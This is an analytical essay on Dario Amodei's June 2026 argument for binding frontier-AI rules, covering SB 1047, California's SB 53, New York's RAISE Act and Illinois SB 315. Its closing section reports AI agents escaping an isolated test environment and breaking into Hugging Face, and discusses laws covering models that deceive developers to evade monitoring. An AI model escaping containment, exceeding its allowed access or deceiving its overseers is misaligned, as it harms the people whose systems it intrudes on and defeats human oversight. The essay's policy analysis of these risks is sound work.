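# Dario Amodei's June 2026 argument that AI is outpacing legislation and that transparency rules are no longer enough

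## The essay of June 2026 and its argument in outline

On 10 June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a long essay on how governments should deal with artificial intelligence. He argues that AI is improving faster than legislatures can act, and that the laws he had favored until then, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and test results, are no longer enough. He wants governments to have the power to stop the release of a dangerous model. Axios reported the same day, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, that the company's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

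Amodei came to AI from biology and neuroscience. He led research at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, and left to found Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and five colleagues. Anthropic, based in San Francisco, sells a family of models called Claude, so the regulation Amodei calls for would cover his own company. When the essay appeared, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It had also fallen out with the Trump administration after refusing to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026), the government had retaliated by putting Anthropic on a national security blacklist, though the dispute was showing signs of easing by early June. Reuters also reported that Anthropic would need the president's support to advance its proposals.

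The essay is one of a series in which Amodei had already written about the benefits of AI in October 2024 and its dangers in January 2026. He returned to legislation in another essay on 30 November 2026, which Stanton (2026) covered the same day in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

Anthropic released two policy documents alongside the June essay. The Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) sets out duties for the largest AI developers and measures to help society withstand biological and cyber attacks. The Economic Policy Framework (Anthropic, 2026) deals with job losses, with separate recommendations for unemployment of about 5 percent, about 10 percent, and higher than the United States has ever had. On a web page that shares the essay's title, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic also promises $350 million, of which $200 million is for research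 on economic policy and $150 million for a national fellowship program.

The essay covers five policy areas: regulation and public safety, the economy and taxation, scientific innovation, the balance between state power and civil liberties, and the position of democracies in world politics. The argument about disclosure and binding rules appears in the opening and in the first of these areas. Amodei does not want more regulation everywhere. In medicine, he worries more that regulators will hold up good new drugs than that they will miss important risks.

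### Frontier models, scaling laws and the country of geniuses

The rules that Amodei wants would apply to frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and usually also among the most expensive to train. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task, such as writing a computer program, translating a contract and answering a question about chemistry.

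Developers train such a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes. Developers measure it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. The largest training runs of 2025 probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards*, a summary of a scientific assessment that more than 100 experts helped write.

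Scaling laws relate compute to performance. The best-known statement is *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), which Amodei co-wrote while at OpenAI. The team trained language models ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion and measured how badly each one predicted text it had not seen in training. The error fell smoothly as the models, the data and the compute grew. In their fit, doubling the number of parameters cuts the error by about 5 percent, and ten times the compute, used efficiently, cuts it by about 11 percent. A developer can therefore forecast roughly how well a larger model will predict text before training it.

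The curve relates prediction error to computing power, and each further cut in error takes a multiple of the compute already used. Fast progress over time therefore depends on compute that keeps multiplying, as it has since 2012, or on better methods. Kaplan and his colleagues measured prediction error, which is narrower than ability. Amodei's statement in June that scaling laws predict "an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities" goes well beyond what they measured. It rests on developers' later experience that models with lower error are generally better at programming, mathematics and much else. Whether that will continue is less certain. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically.

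Amodei expects the growth to lead to what he calls powerful AI. His October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, defines this as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do through a computer whatever a person working remotely can do. It works by itself on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. It has no body, though it can operate robots and laboratory equipment. The computers that trained the model could afterwards run millions of copies of it, separately or together, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Because there would be so many copies, Amodei calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In January 2026 he asked readers to imagine 50 million geniuses, and by June his figure was 100 million, with 10 million of them assigned to making drones.

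Amodei has also become firmer about timing. In 2024 he thought that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he saw a decent chance of it within one or two years and a very strong chance within the next few, but he cautioned that AI might not advance anywhere near as fast as he imagined. In June he drops most of January's hedging and writes that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws hold for another year or two.

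### Treebeard

The essay opens with a side plot from J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*. Two Hobbits try to rouse Treebeard, a wise and ponderous tree-like giant, to defend his forest against an army that is cutting it down. In Amodei's telling, a single greeting between trees can take Treebeard all day, which leaves the Hobbits little hope of rousing his kind in time. AI and political institutions remind him of this story.

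The analogy is a little loose about who stands for whom. In The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Treebeard is the political system, the Hobbits are Anthropic and others who raised the alarm early, and the army is the threat from unregulated AI. That reading fits the plot, but Amodei's next sentence contrasts Treebeard's slowness with the speed of AI itself, not with the speed of the people who warn about it.

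Amodei grants that governments should usually be slow to use their grave powers, but he worries that AI is advancing much faster than they legislate. In the several years that Congress can take to act, he writes, AI can go "from an amusing toy to the full country of geniuses".

The essay ends by returning to Treebeard, more hopefully. Amodei thinks that visible evidence of risk, early signs of economic gain and disruption, and a public backlash against unregulated AI have together made policymakers unusually willing to act. In his words, "Treebeard and his forest are waking up." In Tolkien's story, Treebeard's people, the Ents, deliberate for three days and then march on Isengard, the fortress of the wizard Saruman, whose servants have been felling their trees. They tear down its outer walls and turn a river to flood it. Amodei presumably hopes Congress will also act decisively after slow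 deliberation. But the Ents could act the same day they agreed, while Congress would still have to write and pass a law, and an agency would then have to learn to apply it.

### The argument in six steps

Amodei does not number his argument. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. AI improves very fast.
2. Legislation takes years.
3. While the risks were unclear, disclosure was the right rule.
4. The risks are now clear.
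5. Disclosure cannot stop a dangerous release.
6. Governments therefore need binding rules now, with room to tighten them later.

He states every step except the fifth, which he largely leaves the reader to fill in.

To show how fast AI is moving, Amodei says that models could hardly write a sensible line of code four years ago and now write most of the code at the big AI developers, with similar gains in fields such as biology, mathematics and law. He gives no figures or cases to show that legislation is slow, beyond the remark about Congress, and apparently expects readers to agree.

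The defense of disclosure (step 3) describes what Anthropic believed in 2023 and 2024, and it draws on two older ideas about regulation. The first, which Amodei credits to the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. The second, the Collingridge dilemma, is that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Hayek's point is a reason to wait, but waiting too long risks the problem Collingridge described. Bengio and colleagues describe much the same problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which early action can entrench measures that do not work and delay can leave society exposed.

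Amodei initially favored transparency rules, which make developers disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents but give no one the power to stop a release because of risk. These laws were meant to produce evidence that legislators could later use to write precise rules, and Anthropic supported them in California, New York and Illinois. In January 2026 Amodei was still recommending "limited rules" until people learned whether the evidence supported stronger ones, but about five months later he argued for binding regulation.

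According to Amodei, the change since then is that the risks are now "clearly here" (step 4). His main evidence is about cyber attacks. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, discovered thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. He believes that biological risks "may soon follow", and that serious risks from AI systems acting on their own may not be far behind. Amodei regards the first danger as proven, but the others are forecasts, so a reader can accept that AI now finds dangerous flaws in software and still doubt that biological weapons come next.

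On the limits of disclosure (step 5), Amodei writes only that measures like transparency laws "are not enough" and that it is time to go beyond them. Anthropic comes closer to giving a reason in other documents. On the launch page for its safety framework, the company writes that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and attributes this to the pace of AI progress, which does not explain what disclosure fails to do. In the framework itself, it adds that self-assessment is not enough and that disclosure and outside evaluation need real enforcement.

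Amodei's unstated reasoning is probably that a pure disclosure law would let a developer test a model, find that it would help someone build a weapon, publish the finding and release the model anyway. No one would have the authority to prevent the danger. A defender of disclosure could answer that publication still puts pressure on developers, because customers, investors and courts read these documents, and a company that has admitted a danger in writing may be easier to sue. Amodei does not discuss this answer in the essay. It is weak for catastrophes, since a lawsuit comes after the harm, but it has some weight for lesser harms.

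The conclusion (step 6) gets the most space. Amodei compares frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill many people if designed or operated badly. He bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft. He argues that frontier models should go through technical testing and auditing, and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of any that fall short. Stricter measures might be necessary, he adds, if the most powerful systems come to look less like airplanes and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials". He does not propose those measures yet, writing, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves."

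Amodei wants lawmakers to act quickly because AI is outpacing legislation, and the new evidence is why he now prefers binding rules to disclosure. These two arguments fit together less well than the essay suggests. If Congress needs several years and AI needs only one or two, waiting for clear risks before legislating means the law will come too late, which was already a reason to start on binding rules in 2023. Amodei concedes part of this when he writes that the steps policymakers are now taking lag AI's progress by at least a year. He argues in defense that nobody knew enough in 2023 and 2024 to design the right binding rules, and that few policymakers would have wanted them. Disclosure laws, export controls on chips and data on AI's effects on jobs at least kept options open.

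Amodei thinks stricter measures could become necessary "perhaps relatively soon", but he would again wait for the danger to take shape before asking for them. To avoid a second delay, he wants governments to lay the foundations now for a quicker response. Their ability to respond quickly depends largely on whether the first binding law lets an agency tighten the rules without going back to Congress.

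## 2023 and 2024: why Amodei hesitated over binding rules

Amodei defends his earlier caution by saying that nobody knew enough in 2023 and 2024 to write good binding rules, an argument that draws on Hayek and Collingridge. Anthropic already thought that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or do great harm on its own. But Amodei argues that a law written in advance could have burdened developers with useless requirements and missed the worst risks. He does not mention that he asked the Senate for mandatory safety tests in July 2023.

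### Hayek and Collingridge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, an essay on economic planning, Hayek (1945) asks whether one central authority or many separate people should decide how a society uses its resources. Much of what they need to know, he argues, is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper, for example, knows which steamers are about to sail half empty. No one can pass all such knowledge to a central board, because it changes too fast and statistics average away the details that matter. Prices help coordinate people's decisions instead. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people who use tin economize without needing to know why.

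Amodei can fairly use Hayek's argument against early AI rules, but it fits AI safety only loosely. Hayek accepted that well-chosen experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge, though someone still has to choose them. Whether a model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus is a scientific question, unlike Hayek's example of which steamers have room. A developer also learns little from prices about harm to strangers. A narrower version of Hayek's point is stronger, because in 2024 the companies that built frontier models had most of the practical experience of testing them.

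David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out his dilemma in 1980. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes him as saying that control is still possible once the harms are apparent but "has become costly and slow".

Genus and Stirling complain that other scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's work, including his advice on how to handle it. He advised people to prefer decisions they can easily correct, which means keeping other options open, moving in small steps and continuing to look for mistakes. He also warned that competition between firms or countries makes correction harder, and that experts tend to serve the large organizations that commission their work.

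So Collingridge advised more than just waiting. A disclosure law partly follows his advice, because it is easy to undo and helps people notice mistakes. But while a government collects information, companies and their customers keep building around the technology, which makes the technology harder to change. An early binding law would also have fitted his advice if it could be revised quickly. His warning about experts applies to Amodei too, who was advising legislators about his own industry while running one of its leading companies.

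### The Senate testimony of July 2023

Amodei testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 25 July 2023. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) urged senators to make policy for the AI of two or three years later, because the technology was improving so quickly. He was most worried about biology. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to find out whether AI could supply the steps in making a biological weapon that textbooks and Google do not. The models of the day could supply some of those steps, but incompletely and unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that, without safeguards, models would supply all of them within two to three years (by mid-2025 to mid-2026).

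Amodei recommended that the United States secure its supply of chips, protect trained models from theft, set up a testing and auditing regime, and fund research on how to test. He wrote that new models "should have to pass a rigorous battery of safety tests" during development and again before release. Seven companies had just promised the White House that they would do some testing voluntarily. Amodei suggested that legislation could go further by making the tests mandatory for all models and requiring models to pass before deployment. He proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, oversee this. He accepted that the standards might slow AI development substantially, and wrote that "this may be a necessary outcome". In his spoken remarks, published in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he added that third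 parties and government security experts should run some of the tests.

Most of what Amodei proposed in June 2026 was already in his 2023 proposals, including the comparison with cars and airplanes. He went further in 2023 by asking for tests of all models at regular points during training, while the 2026 essay limits mandatory testing to models above a threshold of computing power. He began with binding tests, retreated to disclosure, and then returned to binding tests, although the essay gives the impression that he moved from disclosure to binding rules as the evidence came in.

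Amodei's testimony partly explains the retreat. He told the senators that the science of testing AI was in its infancy, and that developers could not easily learn everything a model might do without first releasing it widely. Two months later Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a set of voluntary rules under which models that pass certain thresholds of ability must have stronger safeguards. Anthropic then found these rules harder to apply than it had expected. Another, less flattering reason may have been that the Senate was discussing general principles, whereas a year later California had a detailed bill, with penalties, that would apply to Anthropic. It is hard to tell from the public documents how much each reason mattered.

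Amodei's other defense is that few policymakers wanted binding rules at the time. This was true of Congress as a whole, but not of everyone at the hearing. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee record, the chair, Richard Blumenthal, proposed licenses for companies engaged in high-risk AI development, and testing by outside parties or a new agency. The other two witnesses, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, also supported licensing. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, doubted that the Senate would do anything, since it had talked for years about regulating large technology companies and passed nothing meaningful.

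### SB 1047 and Anthropic's two letters

The first serious attempt at a binding law for frontier models in the United States came from California. State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, known as SB 1047, and both houses passed it in late August 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", which chiefly meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyber attacks on critical infrastructure or from a model acting with little human oversight. A developer would have had to:

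- write, publish and follow a safety and security protocol, and be able to shut the model down completely, before training began
- assess before release whether the model could cause critical harm, and hold it back if the risk was unreasonable
- hire an outside auditor every year from January 2026
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

The attorney general could sue a developer and ask a court for an injunction. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. No one needed a license or an official's approval to release a model. The developer first judged its own model, and the auditor checked whether the developer had complied with the law.

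An earlier version was tougher. It would have created a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, to issue guidance on safety protocols, and the state could have sued for large penalties over a poor protocol even if no harm had occurred. Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee on 23 July that it would not support this version. (Amodei refers in the essay to "my two public letters" on the bill, though Hank Dempsey, who handled state and local policy for the company, signed this one.)

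Anthropic's main objection was that no one yet knew what worked. Its leaders, including Amodei, had spent months drafting the RSP, but the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities. State officials, who had never built a frontier model, could easily require the wrong things. Anthropic also worried that a new agency with a broad, vague mandate might act on its own opinions or political agenda.

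Anthropic proposed that the state rely on deterrence. Each company would have to publish a protocol but could decide what to put in it. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a company failed to publish or follow its protocol, made false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe happened and a weak protocol had contributed to it, the company would share the liability. Anthropic argued that courts rightly do not blame a laptop maker when a terrorist uses its laptop to plan an attack, but that a developer can train an AI model to refuse to help.

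This answers Hayek's worry quite well, because it leaves the choice of precautions to the people who know the technology. It protects much less well against catastrophe. Anthropic considered it an advantage that honest skeptics could choose, "at their own peril", not to guard against dangers they did not believe in. But the public would share the peril, and a catastrophe could easily cause more damage than any company could pay for.

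The legislature accepted many of the changes, including dropping the Frontier Model Division and narrowing the state's power to sue before harm had occurred. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, signed by Amodei, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain. It still disliked the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It also feared that the attorney general might overreach by seeking injunctions before any harm, although Amodei called for a power of that kind in 2026.

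Two passages in the August letter support Amodei's claim that he has been consistent. He thought prescriptive rules could make sense once best practices were better established, "perhaps in as little as 2-3 years", so he was postponing such rules rather than rejecting them. The June 2026 essay came about two months before the two-year mark. He also expected that within one to three years AI would develop abilities that people could seriously misuse in cyber attacks and biology, and he doubted that Congress would act in time.

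Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, so it never became law, although Amodei's essay calls it "a 2024 California law". The governor's reasons only partly matched Anthropic's. Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Anthropic did not object to a law aimed at the most expensive models, and Amodei's 2026 proposal has a compute threshold too. Newsom was closer to Anthropic's position when he asked for rules based on evidence about how AI was developing, but he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

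### The eighteen-month window

On 31 October 2024, a month after the veto, Anthropic published *The case for targeted regulation*, urging governments to act within eighteen months. It pointed to fast progress on two tests. On SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, the best score it cited had risen from about 2 percent to 49 percent in a year. On the hardest part of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the top score had risen from 39 percent to 77 percent in ten months, compared with 81 percent for human experts. Anthropic conceded that frontier models still gave only a little more help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons than the internet and existing software did, but said this extra help was growing rapidly.

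Anthropic described its RSP as a prototype for regulation. It wanted a law that would require developers to publish similar policies and their risk evaluations, with some way to check that these were accurate. It also wanted the law to push developers toward good policies, because if the law required only disclosure, "companies could simply declare very weak safety and security practices". Regulators might name the threats that a policy must address or set standards for it. Amodei had made the same point to Newsom in August.

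Anthropic did not think transparency alone was sufficient in 2024, which fits poorly with the claim on the launch page of its June 2026 framework that it is "no longer" sufficient. Amodei's essay matches the record better where he writes that measures such as transparency laws were "not enough" but felt like all that was possible.

Governments missed Anthropic's eighteen-month deadline, which passed on 30 April 2026, about six weeks before Amodei's essay appeared. By then California and New York had disclosure laws, but Congress had not passed binding rules for frontier models.

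Anthropic shares some of the responsibility. In 2025 it backed disclosure laws, and when it endorsed California's SB 53, it contrasted that bill with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Amodei had described SB 1047 less harshly in August 2024, when he told Newsom that the amended bill left the details of a safety protocol up to each company. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a disclosure law may well have been the most that could pass, but it left out the stronger incentives that Anthropic had called essential a year earlier.

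### The 95 percent remark

Amodei makes his best argument for caution in a footnote to the June essay. He writes that if Anthropic gives itself a rigid list of safety requirements for future models, requirements that turn out to matter very little are likely to take up 95 percent of its compliance work, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing from the list. He says this has happened several times with the company's own voluntary policies, including the RSP.

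He gives no breakdown, and the figure reads more like an illustration than a measurement. It is also slightly at odds with what Anthropic told California in July 2024, that the RSP was an effective way to manage risk and a reasonable burden for a large developer. Both can be true if the policy worked because Anthropic kept changing it. The company had released an updated version by October 2024, after about a year.

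Amodei worried that a legislature would make the same mistakes as Anthropic and then be stuck with them, because a law is harder to revise than a company's own rules. This is a good argument against writing a detailed checklist into a statute, but a weaker one against binding law in general. A legislature can require a result and leave the method to developers, or let an agency update the details. SB 1047 did some of both. Developers would have had to take "reasonable care" to avoid critical harm, and a state agency would have revised the compute thresholds every year from 2027.

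Both approaches have drawbacks that Anthropic complained about at the time. It found the language about reasonable care ambiguous, and it distrusted officials with wide discretion. It is very hard to write a law that is neither rigid nor vague and that gives officials little discretion, which is probably why the company fell back on liability in 2024. By 2026 Amodei had accepted that officials need discretion, and he asked for safeguards against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

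### The case against waiting

In 2024, supporters of SB 1047 thought waiting was a mistake. In his press release *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* (2024), Senator Scott Wiener said that AI developers themselves acknowledged the risks were real and rapidly increasing, but that their promises were voluntary and unenforceable, and Congress was paralyzed. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble" because catastrophic threats might appear quickly. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, had backed the bill because he wanted "legislation with real teeth".

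SB 1047 named risks similar to those on Amodei's 2026 list for mandatory testing, although he writes that the exact form of the risks was unclear in 2023 and 2024. The bill covered weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks on critical infrastructure, and models acting with little human oversight. Amodei's list has biological weapons, cybersecurity, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the others. The bill included a rough forerunner of this last risk, since developers would have had to consider whether a model could help create another dangerous model. In his 2023 testimony, Amodei himself had asked for tests covering biology, cyber attacks and escape from human control. Legislators in 2024 therefore had a good idea of which risks to worry about, and Amodei had told them roughly when to expect them.

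They lacked reliable tests and proven safeguards. This is the strongest part of Amodei's defense, especially as an objection to the early version of the bill, which would have let the state penalize a developer for a poor protocol before anyone knew what a good one looked like. It is a weaker objection to the version that Newsom vetoed, which Amodei himself thought was probably worth having.

No one can know whether that version would have made AI safer by June 2026. The first audits would have begun that year, and auditors, with few established standards to work with, might have spent their time on paperwork, as Amodei feared. But California would also have had auditors with some experience of frontier developers, a board to oversee the rules, and an attorney general who could ask a court to stop a release. The country had to start building such powers from scratch when Amodei decided in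 2026 that it needed them.

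## 2025: what transparency laws require and what they have shown

On 5 June 2025, a year before *Policy on the AI Exponential* appeared, Amodei wrote a guest essay for The New York Times opposing a proposal in Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. He wanted federal transparency rules instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. His main objection was that ten years was far too long, because he believed AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, and "in 10 years, all bets are off" (Fortune, 2025). He also warned that the moratorium would leave "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop", as quoted in The Verge Today's *Anthropic’s CEO wrote an op-ed against the proposed 10-year moratorium*.

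Congress dropped the freeze. A month after the essay, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed rules that Congress, a state or an international body could adopt. They would apply only to the largest developers, for example those with revenue of about $100 million a year. Each developer would publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces the risk that its models will help people make weapons of mass destruction or will cause harm by acting on their own. It would certify its own compliance with the framework. With each new model, it would publish a system card describing the model's tests, results and safeguards. Lying about compliance would be illegal. Anthropic did not ask for outside audits or any power to stop a release.

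The company called these rules "interim steps", needed because agreed safety standards could take months or years to develop. It wanted them in law so that developers could not later withdraw the disclosures they were making voluntarily, and so that policymakers would have evidence about whether they needed to go further.

Anthropic also based its case for a light law on the speed of AI. It argued that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because testing methods go out of date within months. A year later Amodei cited the same speed as a reason for mandatory tests. Both positions can be right if an agency can revise its tests as fast as they go out of date, though few agencies work that quickly. Whether a law should be light or strict depends more on how dangerous the models are, and on what disclosure can do about that danger, than on speed alone.

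### California, New York and Illinois

Three states have passed laws along these lines. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, came first, and the other two copy much of it. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning those whose revenue passed $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must:

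- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it
- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarizes its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models inside the company
- report critical safety incidents to the same office
- make no materially false or misleading statement about any of this, unless it did so in good faith and reasonably.

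The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold have lighter duties, and the law sets no fines for them.

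SB 53 requires somewhat more than disclosure, because a large company that violates its own published framework also breaks the law. A company could therefore be fined for releasing a kind of model it had promised in its framework not to release.

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and announced that the legislature had agreed to change it. She signed the changes on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, closely follows California's law. Its main addition is an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules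 and require further reports. Large developers must register with the office and pay its costs.

The last of these laws came from Illinois, where Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, nearly four weeks after Amodei's essay. It is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Every year from 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor that has no financial interest in it. The auditor may see unredacted documents and must report whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions.

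| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Mostly 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Not in this act | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
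| First yearly state report on incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

When Amodei wrote in June 2026 that transparency laws were not enough, only California's was in force, and it was five months old. He did not cite any experience under it. He might be right for at least three reasons. Developers assess their own models, an honest report of danger does not stop a release, and reports often come too late to help. A disclosure law could address the first problem by requiring outside audits and the third by setting earlier deadlines, but stopping a release would require a separate power.

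### Developers grade themselves

Under SB 53 a developer writes its own framework, chooses the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, runs the tests and decides whether the model has passed. The state can punish the developer for lying or for breaking its own rules, but not for writing weak ones. The developer may also loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

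Before the law took effect, outside groups that rated developers' safety practices were unimpressed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, collects several of these ratings. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, found that only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. SaferAI, which rates how companies manage risk, gave the highest-scoring company 34 percent. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded developers on how well they kept voluntary promises that companies had made in Seoul in 2024. It gave Anthropic a B– and other leading developers a C or worse.

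These grades are a reason to doubt that developers will hold themselves to high standards, but they are weaker evidence about SB 53 because they mostly concern voluntary practice. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law itself against ten principles for governing AI and called it "foundational but limited". But the analysis came out on 11 January, ten days after the law took effect, so it could assess only the law's text, not its effects.

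The first public accusation under SB 53 came a month later. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released a programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and rated it "high" for cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released it without the safeguards that the company's own framework required for that rating (Intelligibberish, *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law*, 2026). Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that a violation could cost OpenAI millions of dollars. The company told her that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

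Disclosure worked up to a point in this case. A small outside group could check OpenAI's conduct against its promises within days because the company had published both the framework and the rating. But the group could only make an accusation, since SB 53 does not let private groups sue a company for violating its framework. No independent auditor had to examine the safeguards either. If the attorney general sued, the two sides would argue over the meaning of a document that OpenAI wrote and could have written more loosely.

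Illinois's audits should help with disputes like this one, because an auditor with access to internal documents can find out whether a safeguard was in place. But the auditor will mostly measure a company against its own framework, so a developer with low standards could pass. The audit includes a detailed assessment of internal controls, which may expose some weak practices, but the law does not require the auditor to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

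Outsiders may also find it hard to tell which models the laws cover. All three states set a threshold of training compute, but none requires developers to disclose in their public reports how much they used. CSIS noted that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10²⁶ operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. CSIS concluded that in practice California's law would cover only those two companies. Yet Anthropic published a framework under SB 53 in December 2025 and described itself as one of the developers that should be transparent. CSIS was probably relying on an incomplete list, and a developer could use the same uncertainty to avoid the law.

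### An honest warning does not stop a release

SB 53 requires a developer to publish its risk assessment "before, or concurrently with" release. OpenAI announced the high rating of GPT-5.3-Codex and released the model at the same time. Even if the Midas Project was wrong and every promised safeguard was in place, the episode shows that the law allows a company to release a model with a high rating, as long as it discloses the rating and follows its own framework.

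Under SB 53, a company that breaks its framework faces a fine of at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of the smallest company the fine applies to, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of more than $10 million for a violation that caused harm, even for the cheapest model it covered. The bad publicity from a fine under SB 53 may matter more than the money.

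The best example of restraint is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of software vulnerabilities, only to a limited set of vetted organizations. CSIS approves of this decision but notes that it depended entirely on the developer's willingness: "No authority could have compelled that decision". Another company might have released a similar model for commercial reasons. CSIS also points out that an early version of New York's bill would have prohibited developers from deploying high-risk models, but the legislature removed this provision.

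This is the strongest argument for Amodei's position, because it holds even if everyone follows the rules. Pressure from customers also does little to prevent the worst dangers. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the people at risk are not the ones buying access, so they have no say.

### Reports come late, and few people see them

Because a developer may publish its report on the day of release, outside experts have no guaranteed time to examine a model before the public gets it. Incident reports come even later, and the laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. Under all three laws, a developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone or causes a catastrophe as the laws define one. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, that can count without any harm, but only if the deception occurs outside a test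 designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

The attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows how this definition might apply in practice. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models when about 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped their isolated environment and broke into the platform. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days and reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The attack was serious, but nothing in that account suggests that anyone was hurt or that the damage came near $1 billion. Under SB 53, OpenAI would probably have had to report it as a critical safety incident only if the agents' behavior met the test for deception, and lawyers could dispute whether it did.

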